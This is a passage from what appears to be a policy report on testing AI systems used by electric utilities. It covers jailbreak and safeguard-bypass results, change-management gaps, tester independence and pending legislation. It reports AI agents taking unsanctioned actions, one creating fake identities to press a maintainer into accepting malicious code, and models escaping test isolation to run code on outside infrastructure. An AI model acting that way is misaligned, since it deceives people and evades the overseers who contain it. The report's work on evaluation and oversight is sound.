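Scale's rate of below 1% does not necessarily contradict GAO's four successes out of four, because Scale sent each prompt only once, without any follow-up. At 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The tests also covered different subjects, since Scale tested general cyber misuse and GAO's grid scenarios were physical.

Scale's scoring method is more useful than its totals. Graders judge what the user asked for before they see the answer. They then judge how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. An explanation leaves most of the work to the user, while working code leaves very little. Scale scores whole conversations because several answers that look harmless can be dangerous together.

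Oathout and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. Such refusals are a problem for energy companies. A grid planner doing N-1 analysis has to ask which failures would overload the remaining lines, and an attacker might ask the same question. A model that refused both would make the planner's work harder without necessarily stopping the attacker, who could use an open-weight model instead.

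Testers can also measure safeguards by recording how long skilled people need to defeat them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. If defeating the weaker safeguards took 15 minutes, defeating the stronger ones would take ten hours. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it had tested. A utility can learn more from the hours of effort than from a "passed" or "failed" result, because the hours give some idea of which attackers the safeguards would stop.

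### Why the results differ

| Test | Safeguards | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Not stated in the published account | A complete attack plan; criteria not stated | Roughly 90% for the top three models |
| AI Security Institute, Cooling Tower | Not stated in the published accounts | All seven steps of a simulated attack | 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview in May |
| AI Security Institute, Zero Energy | Disabled | Compromise of a simulated corporate network | 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
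| Booz Allen | Not stated in the published account | Each of eight objectives on real and simulated equipment | All eight, number of attempts not stated |
| GAO | On, then bypassed | A plan that experts and field checks found workable | Four of four chatbots, two of them on the grid |
| Scale AI | On | A specific, attack-oriented answer to one prompt | Under 1% to 44% |

The 90% from Frenos and the 30% from Cooling Tower are compatible, because carrying out an attack is harder than planning one and the two groups probably tested different models. The results on open-weight models are harder to reconcile. In the Frenos study, the best foreign open-weight model outscored three frontier models, but the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. The open-weight model in the Frenos study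 could have scored higher without being more capable if it refused far fewer requests than the three frontier models did. Frenos could settle this by publishing each model's refusal rate.

None of these figures appears to come from comparing people who had a model with similar people who did not. That comparison, the subject of NIST's draft guide on "uplift", would show how many more people could now attack a utility, which is what the utility most wants to know. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are putting their own technical problems to public models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. If a lack of engineering knowledge holds most attackers back, a model that supplies it could help them more than one that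 writes better code.

A trial comparing people with and without a model would be expensive, because a small one gives an imprecise result. Suppose 20 people with a model and 20 without one each try to take over a simulated substation, and 12 succeed in the first group and 5 in the second. The difference is 35 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 64 points. The testers would also have to decide whether to recruit students, to learn whether a model turns beginners into a threat, or control engineers, to learn how much it adds to an insider's abilities.

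## What happens to test results after deployment

A test result applies to one version of an AI system on one grid, and both change after deployment. Vendors update their models, utilities add tools and equipment, and staff get used to the system. But daily use produces evidence that no test can, because the system makes thousands of decisions with real data.

### Where energy companies use AI

On September 17, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies within 60 days, Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The utilities must also report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission will compare the policies with common governance frameworks,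 but Walton does not mention any duty to test the systems.

Some uses of AI by utilities are already public. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up network capacity for large new customers. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation.

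Dairyland Power Cooperative in Wisconsin built its own generative AI platform, VoltWrite, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Stewart and colleagues describe field inspectors using VoltWrite through augmented-reality glasses.

These systems, such as the demand forecasts at Santee Cooper and the maintenance assistant at California ISO, appear to inform staff rather than control equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT suggested real-time recommendations for control room operators as a possible use of machine learning. Marc Spieler of NVIDIA told Utility Dive that humans would remain in the loop "for now".

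The situation is less clear for AI systems closer to the equipment. Stewart and colleagues write that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault usually means disconnecting part of the network, so some of these systems may act without waiting for a person. Stewart and colleagues recommend a fallback and manual control for actions with serious consequences.

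According to Wilden, uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

### What a year of use can show

Suppose an operator agent makes 10,000 recommendations in its first year, and none would have caused an unsafe state. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, compared with 2% for the fictional town's 150 trials without a failure. However, all 150 trials included an attack, and the year may have included none, so the year's record is almost no evidence of how the agent handles attacks, though it is good evidence of how it performs in ordinary operation.

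Even for ordinary days, the 0.03% bound is too low. Many days are alike, so the 10,000 recommendations amount to fewer than 10,000 independent trials. Staff may also have missed some failures. If they would notice only half of all unsafe recommendations, a year with no recorded failures gives a bound of 0.06%.

Experience is more useful for estimating numbers that were guesses in the fictional town example, such as how often operators reject bad advice and how often suspicious messages arrive. To learn either, the utility has to record what the agent read, what it recommended and what the operator did next.

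### How a vendor's update can escape CIP-010

CIP-010 is the NERC standard on changes to important grid computers. NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) sets out the existing rules alongside their replacement. Under the existing rules, a company keeps a baseline that lists the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source applications, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. When a change departs from the baseline, the company must authorize and document it, then verify that it has not harmed the required security controls. For the highest-impact systems, the company must usually test the change first.

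An AI system can change without any of these entries changing. Suppose a control centre uses an agent to advise on maintenance. Three identical lines, each rated at 400 MW, equally share the power flowing into a city. In tests before deployment, the agent always applied the N-1 check. With one line out for maintenance, losing a second would leave the third carrying all the power, so the agent approved the work only when the total flow was 400 MW or less.

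The vendor then replaces the language model, which runs on the vendor's own servers. The new model writes clearer answers, but it often checks only whether the two remaining lines can share the power. It approves the work at 700 MW, because each would carry 350 MW. If one of them failed, the last line would carry 700 MW, 75% more than its rating.

At the control centre, all five kinds of baseline entry are the same as the day before, so the company has no change to authorize and may not know that the vendor made one. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works on these standards, warns of this problem and describes two other changes that a utility's change process might miss. Staff may give a tool that already has approval access to data it did not use before, and a vendor may add a feature to a product that the utility cleared long ago.

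If the model ran on the company's own server, an update would probably change the recorded version of some software and so trigger the change process. But that process checks security controls, such as passwords and network barriers. The updated agent could pass those checks and still approve the work at 700 MW.

The replacement standard, CIP-010-5, does not solve this. It drops the list of baseline entries and requires companies to authorize changes that alter the behaviour of security controls. NERC gives software updates as an example of a change that may do so, but a company could decide that a new AI model on its server affects no security control and so needs no authorization. The new wording could therefore cover fewer model updates than the old wording.

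FERC approved the replacement standard in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), mainly to accommodate virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. The order took effect on May 26, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), and the new standard becomes mandatory in 2028. The first date on which companies can adopt it early is six months after the order took effect.

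A contract can require more here than the standard does. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) notes that power companies must demonstrate compliance even when a vendor performs the work, and may need the vendor's documents overnight during an audit. A utility could use its vendor contract to secure access to those documents, and also to require notice of every model change and the right to keep the tested version until it has tested the new one.

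Small utilities will find this harder because they have weak bargaining power. Stewart and colleagues report that many small utilities have moved to cloud services quickly, partly because regulators watch them less closely. Unannounced updates may therefore be most common at utilities with few CIP requirements.

### When the grid or the staff change

Test results can also go out of date when the AI system hasn't changed. Forecasting models learn how electricity demand varies with the weather and the time of day. Stewart and colleagues explain that a data centre's demand depends on how much computing its customers want. A model tested on years of ordinary demand may therefore face conditions its tests didn't cover when a large data centre opens nearby.

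Growing demand could also invalidate the proof for the fictional town's limiter, which assumed a peak of 4 MW. If a new factory raises the peak to 5 MW, the limiter still allows solar output to be as low as 1 MW. With one line out of service, the voltage would then be 1.01 + 0.02 × (1 − 5) = 0.93, below the 0.95 limit.

A model's performance can change over time, usually because conditions no longer match its training data. Leonard Wills, a reliability specialist at the power plant services company NAES, includes this problem, called drift, in a summary of CISA's advice to power plants. A utility can detect drift in a demand forecaster by comparing its forecasts with customers' actual use. An operator agent is harder to monitor because nobody finds out what would have happened if the operator had ignored its advice.

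The people who check the agent also change after deployment. Stewart and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could condition people not to understand the system it depends on. If the fictional town's operators came to trust the agent and missed three in ten bad recommendations instead of one in ten, the expected outage time would triple from 1.2 to 3.6 hours a year, even though the agent had not become worse.

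### Which changes should trigger a new test

According to Ampyx Cyber, changes to models, prompts, data sources, integrations, permissions and vendor features can alter an AI system's behaviour. A utility should add changes to its grid and staff to this list.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | New test |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Any response may be different | Full test, including a new search by attackers |
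| New standing instructions | Their effect depends on the model | Past failures again, then new random trials |
| New tool, data source or permission | Attackers may have another way in, or the agent may be able to do more | Attacks aimed at the new connection |
| New vendor feature | Nobody tested the product with it | Keep it off until testers have attacked it |
| New line, power plant or large customer | The same advice may have a different physical effect | Recalculate the limits and repeat the severe cases |
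| Weather or demand outside the tested range | The result never covered these conditions | Staff take over, then testers extend the range |
| Fewer or less experienced operators | They may catch fewer mistakes | Exercise with good and bad advice mixed together |
| Failure or near miss in use | The test missed something | Reproduce it, then try variations |

A utility can't practically repeat every test after each model update. At ten minutes per trial, 150 random trials take one simulator 25 hours, which is manageable even if the vendor updates the model every month, but repeating a ten-day search by two skilled attackers that often is not.

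A shorter test of 30 new trials takes five hours and can find large problems. If an update has raised the failure rate to 10%, the test has a 96% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.9^30). If the update has raised the rate to only 3%, the chance is about 60%. The utility could run the short test first and reject an obviously worse update the same day, but it should keep the old version in service until the full test is complete.

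It could also run the new version alongside the old for a few weeks and show operators only the old version's advice. Engineers would examine every disagreement. In the maintenance example, they would notice the first time the new version approved work at 700 MW and the old one refused.

### Failures and the public record

Ampyx Cyber describes three incidents from 2026 to warn utilities about AI, but none of them involved a utility. In one, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 runs during the AI Security Institute's July cyber testing. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but a human reviewer rejected the code. A grid test that scored only voltages would have missed this kind of behaviour. A red team that also inspected the agent's outgoing messages would have had a good chance of catching it.

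The second incident shows how hard it can be to establish that AI was responsible. RubyGems, a public library of software packages, removed more than 500 malicious packages after a spam campaign. Outside researchers attributed the campaign to AI agents, but the RubyGems team said it could not tell from its evidence whether they were responsible. A utility investigating a bad switching decision could have the same difficulty if it had not logged what its AI agent told the operator.

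An AI failure at an energy company could easily stay out of public view. NERC's incident-reporting standard, CIP-008, covers malicious acts and suspicious events affecting grid computers, so it may not cover bad AI advice that no attacker caused. US utilities must also report large outages to the Energy Department. But if an operator rejects dangerous advice, there is no outage to report, even though hearing about the near miss would help other utilities that use the same product.

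A lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety. Suppose 20 AI failures occurred in a year and each had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none did would be 36% (0.95^20). A lack of reports is better evidence that no disaster occurred, since a blackout across a large city would almost certainly lead to an investigation that examined the control room's software. It is weak evidence about how often operators prevented such a blackout.

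Regulators could collect near misses without exposing individual companies. In the order approving CIP-010-5, FERC told NERC to submit an annual report with anonymized, combined data on companies that claim an exception because their systems can't perform a required security action. NERC could report AI near misses in the same form. New York could also ask for them in its twice-yearly reports.

### Utilities' talks with OpenAI

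In the third incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the isolation controls in an internal cyber test and ran code on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mak (2026), in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, reports that the disclosures heightened utilities' concern about AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and that Anthropic and Meta reported similar exploits by their own models in the following weeks.

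OpenAI's talks with power companies on grid security began on July 20. That month it hosted security chiefs from a dozen large utilities at its headquarters. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met executives from companies including Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Co. and NextEra Energy. Altman described how OpenAI was trying to prevent people from misusing its most advanced models to attack the grid. He also discussed using Daybreak, OpenAI's $1 billion programme for finding and patching software flaws, to strengthen the power companies' defences.

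Mak writes that the more recent meetings were partly about autonomous hacking like that seen at Hugging Face. OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in these meetings, since it is offering services against a risk that its own models demonstrated. Daybreak could still help utilities fix flaws before attackers find them. But a utility that used Daybreak would be deploying another AI system, possibly with access to sensitive software, and would need to test it and retest it after updates.

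John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, acknowledged that utilities can't spend freely on technology because regulators restrict the costs they can recover from customers. That restriction could make it hard to pay for repeated testing. However, the companies at one of the Daybreak meetings serve more than half of the US population, so together they could demand advance notice of model updates.

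## Who does the testing, and how independent they are

OpenAI wants to help utilities defend themselves against the kind of autonomous hacking that its own models carried out at Hugging Face. A utility that accepts this help needs someone outside OpenAI to check the work, but the testers who know a model best usually have the most to lose from a bad result.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, for checking software in reactor safety systems. The standard divides independence into three parts. Testers have technical independence if they did not help build the system and work out for themselves how it might fail. They have managerial independence if they answer to someone outside the development team, choose what to test, and can report problems without the developers' permission. They have financial independence if the developers do not control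 their budget.

A tester can be independent of the developer in some ways but not others. A consultancy that a developer hires brings a fresh perspective, but the developer pays it, may limit what it can attack, and may decide who sees the results. The consultancy would still count as a third party under CISA's definition of red-teaming.

### Five kinds of tester

The developer has by far the best access. It can inspect a model's internal activity and training data, retrain the model and test it again. It can also delay a public release indefinitely, but it loses sales while it waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged another weakness. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*,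 2026).

A contractor that attacks many companies' models learns techniques that a single developer might miss. It has some reason to find flaws, since a red team that never finds any looks like poor value. But it also wants the client to hire it again, and the client sets the scope of the test. A developer could pay for a thorough test of hacking without having the contractor check whether its chatbot would help someone plan a physical attack on a substation.

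The energy company knows its own network, procedures and staff, and it can refuse to deploy a product. It has a reason to test thoroughly because it would bear much of the cost of a blackout, but the managers who chose the product may not want to hear that it failed. Few utilities have staff who specialize in attacking language models.

National laboratories combine power engineering with expertise in AI and cybersecurity. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Christopher Covino writes that the Energy Department's laboratories have the expertise, testbeds and relationships to lead work on AI for operational technology. He suggests that the laboratories develop such systems and then test them with operators. A laboratory that did both would not be technically independent, so a different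 laboratory should attack the finished product.

A security agency such as the NSA knows how hostile governments break into networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. But the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting software flaws, which may give it a reason to keep a useful flaw to itself. The 2026 executive order gives the NSA no power to block a release, although OpenAI restricted a model at the administration's request.

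| Tester | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Power to delay public release | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whole model and its training data | Machine learning; often little power engineering | Loses sales if release is late | Full | Summaries for the largest developers under California law |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Attacks on many models | Wants more work from the client | None, unless the contract grants it | None |
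| Energy company | Its own agent, tools and network; rarely the model's weights | Power engineering | Has already paid for the product, but suffers if it fails | None; can refuse to deploy | None |
| National laboratory | Testbeds and any model a supplier provides | Power engineering and AI | May depend on industry partners or test its own designs | None | No general rule for companies' results |
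| Security agency (NSA) | Models that developers volunteer | Hacking and foreign threats | May want to keep flaws secret; helps write the standard | None in law; some influence in practice | None; its benchmark is classified |

None of the five could test the fictional town's solar agent well on its own. The developer might find a message that misleads the language model but not realize that accepting 6 MW is dangerous when a line is out. The utility would recognize the danger but might never think of the message. A laboratory could combine both kinds of knowledge if the supplier provided the model and the utility provided its network data.

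### What red teams leave out of their papers

Published work on red-teaming shows a similar split in expertise. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, compared 99 papers on red-teaming AI with 69 on traditional cyber red-teaming, using data from an earlier systematic review. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did.

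The AI papers reported fewer stages of testing. None described the pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the system's owner agree on the scope, threat model and rules. None reported scanning for systems an attacker could reach, analysing which weaknesses mattered most, or exploiting ordinary software.

These omissions would matter in a control room. A team that went straight to sending hostile messages to an operator agent might spend ten days without discovering that a badly protected server lets outsiders edit the documents the agent reads. Fixing that server could protect the agent better than weeks of retraining.

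The count is weaker evidence about what commercial red teams do. A researcher who publishes a new way to trick a chatbot has no client to agree on rules with, and companies rarely publish full accounts of their tests. A team may also carry out a stage but leave it out of its paper. A utility should therefore ask contractors which stages they cover rather than assume they skip some.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cyber red-teaming. Opponents argue that AI is different enough to need its own disclosure centres and bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for finding flaws), and that the habits of cybersecurity could hold back a young field. For energy systems, the case for combining AI and cyber red-teaming is strong, since an attacker will use whichever route into the grid is easiest. But a combined team would still need a power engineer to recognize an unsafe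 state.

The researchers also criticize how red teams and the companies they test treat each other. In one case, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from a model, and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. If a laboratory found that one supplier's grid agent obeyed forged maintenance notices, other suppliers would need to know.

Sharing the details is riskier than it is with ordinary software, because many known weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend designs that do not depend on the model being perfectly secure. The fictional town's limiter is one such design. With it, the utility could share a flaw in its agent with less fear that someone would use the flaw to push the voltage out of limits.

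### Access, time and contract terms

An independent tester can still learn little if the developer gives it too little time. Suppose a team has an even chance of finding a particular flaw within ten days, and its daily chance stays constant. It would have only a 13% chance of finding the flaw in two days (1 − 0.5^0.2), but an 87.5% chance in 30 days (1 − 0.5^3). Readers can therefore conclude little from "independent experts found no problem" unless they know how many days the experts had.

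Theo Bearman writes in Rosen and O'Brien's collection that some outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions because developers gave them so little time. The federal review lasts "up to" 30 days, so the government could also have much less time than that.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises for a 2026 investigation of how the company's agents had behaved. Because the data from that visit had limitations, OpenAI invited METR's staff back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but an investigation has limited managerial independence when it depends on invitations from the company being investigated.

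Contracts can also restrict what testers publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. A company can reasonably check for trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether this approval right changed the conclusions. A better contract would let the developer remove specified secrets and require the tester to say how much the developer removed.

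In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

Researchers without a contract face legal risks. Sinha and colleagues report that leading AI companies' usage policies often don't protect people who look for flaws in good faith. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in 2023 that Executive Order 14110 promoted red-teaming but didn't mention the role of independent researchers. US law gives some protection to people who test software security, but it was unclear whether this covered someone who tricked a chatbot into breaking its developer's rules without hacking into a system.

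GAO tested chatbots covertly, so it did not need developers' permission. Its staff had only the access of an ordinary customer, but no developer could limit the test or approve the findings. NIST's AI centre has much deeper access, but developers grant it by agreement and could withdraw it. A developer might be more willing to tighten its terms after an embarrassing result, so some testing should not depend on its goodwill.

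A utility that receives a test report from a supplier should ask:

- who paid for the test and chose its scope
- which version the testers attacked, and for how long
- what access they requested but did not get
- whether the supplier could change or block the report

### Who should judge models against the NSA's standard

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both helps set the classified standard and judges models against it. In an October 2026 article for the group, Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack on industrial equipment, the agency that had approved the benchmark would also interpret the scores.

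Power is slightly less concentrated than this suggests, because the Treasury and CISA share the work on the standard and the NSA director must consult other officials. But these agencies and officials are all part of the same administration, and the framework for the reviews is unpublished.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the models. These are private or university-run organizations that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict work for others, so the centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu's examples are centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon.

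A centre would test the model, and cleared government officials would still make the final decision. This follows FedRAMP, the federal programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. Utilities could then find out whether they qualified and what they would need to change.

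The plan would make the assessors more independent of developers than of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that a long partnership keeps such centres aligned with government priorities, while their independent status lets them give objective advice. Alignment and objectivity can conflict when a centre finds that its sponsor's own benchmark is poor. Sending each assessment to GAO as well would make it harder to suppress.

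Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Idaho and Livermore, are also federally funded research centres. Adding one of them to the list would give the reviews a sponsor outside the Defense Department and testers who know how a grid responds to an attack.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* explains that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but also means that even many security professionals at infrastructure companies will not learn how a model scored. The need for secrecy is a weak objection to Liu's plan, because the proposed assessors already have secure facilities and could work without publishing anything, though each extra organization with access could leak information.

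Another objection is that few outsiders have the necessary skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about a plan OpenAI proposed in June. It suggests that a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers to assess. Bearman thinks government evaluators alone may not keep up with the number of new models. Liu's research centres are a compromise between these positions, but they would compete with the government and the developers for the same specialists.

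Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor also takes time and money. Testing in parallel would limit the delay. If the NSA needs 20 days and a research centre needs 15, testing at the same time takes 20 days, while testing one after the other takes 35, more than the order's maximum. Parallel testing would still require more staff and computing power, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds. A second full assessment is worth a few extra days for a model that can attack industrial equipment unaided, but probably not for an ordinary model update.

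### What the bills would require of evaluators

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act.

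Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on October 16. Both would require outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the most important difference is that Anthropic's draft has no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators. They could certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

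Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This rule would prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

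Developers could also hire several evaluators and show regulators only the most favourable report. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it. If a developer hires three, there is a 66% chance that at least one misses the flaw (1 − 0.7^3), and the developer can submit that evaluator's report alone. If it has to submit all three reports, the chance that none of them identifies the flaw is less than 3% (0.3^3). Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation would therefore do a lot of good, even without licensing.

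An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it found the risk on day 2 of a 20-day assessment, it could legally wait until day 23. For a model that could help someone attack a grid, the 72 hours should start when the evaluator finds the risk.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are much like those in California's SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which appears to exclude the kind of physical attack on the grid that two chatbots helped GAO plan.

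The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. Hashim reports that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Courts can protect a company from a vindictive government, a reasonable concern after the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model. But a utility waiting for protection from a dangerous model would want a temporary order within hours.

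The draft is weaker on evaluators than the framework it came from. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure that they had enough funding and access. Hashim's article is an opinion piece, but it also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic told critics it would revise the draft, but that promise mainly concerned the language overriding state laws.

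In November, Amodei set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. This access would help with the shortage of time and information that outside testers face, but embedding would also put evaluators in daily contact with the people whose work they judge.

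OpenAI's June plan would require government testing before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the evaluators could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would then depend on the government's testing capacity, because models would go through by default if the agency was too overworked to test them in time.

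None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. All the proposals focus on companies that develop advanced models, so a utility's own operator agent could still go without an independent test.

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

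Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei has compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which all have binding safety rules. An airliner cannot carry passengers and a reactor cannot start without a regulator's approval, but no AI evaluator in the United States has that kind of power. Aviation and nuclear power also have long experience of independent checks that failed.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting developers test their own products on a regulator's behalf. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration had authorized Boeing employees to do much of the certification work. A House committee's 2020 investigation found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld important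 information about the software.

The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who responded reported undue pressure. These employees had the access and expertise that outsiders lack, but their employer controlled their careers. Congress later required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work. AI legislation that relies on a developer's own red team would need a similar protection and a way for testers to contact the regulator directly.

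In the 1970s, the US Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion by replacing the Atomic Energy Commission with separate bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Japan's nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power in March 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's owner had estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise more than 15 metres at the site, far above its defences, but gave the regulator that figure only days before the disaster. A parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company.

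A good worst-case calculation was not enough, because nobody with the power to act saw it in time. For an operator agent, a rule requiring serious test failures to be reported to the regulator immediately could matter more than running another hundred trials.

Separate regulators can also be too lenient. In 2001, the NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run for several weeks past the inspection deadline its staff had wanted. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay. People who evaluate AI systems could be lenient for the same reason, even if the developer doesn't pay them, when a failed test would cost the developer billions.

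The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants, much as Amodei wants to embed evaluators in AI companies. It limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Embedded AI evaluators could rotate between developers for the same reason, although developers would worry about their secrets leaking.

Aviation's certification timetable is harder to copy. Boeing applied for certification of the first 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017. An AI model may be out of date within months, and its developer may update it several times before then, so a five-year review of each version would amount to a ban. A permanent testing team that already knows the model family could work much faster, but it would still need the power to stop a bad update.

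Utilities could also adopt a model from the nuclear industry without waiting for Congress. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to evaluate members' plants. The companies pay for it, so it isn't fully independent financially, but they have a reason to want strict evaluations because an accident at one plant can damage the whole industry. Its ratings also affect their insurance costs. Utilities could fund a similar body to red-team operator agents and warn one another about failures.

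The institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly but prevents the public from checking its work. It is backed by a regulator, the NRC, which can order a reactor to shut down. A utility-funded AI tester would have no such backing unless NERC and FERC wrote rules for the AI systems themselves.
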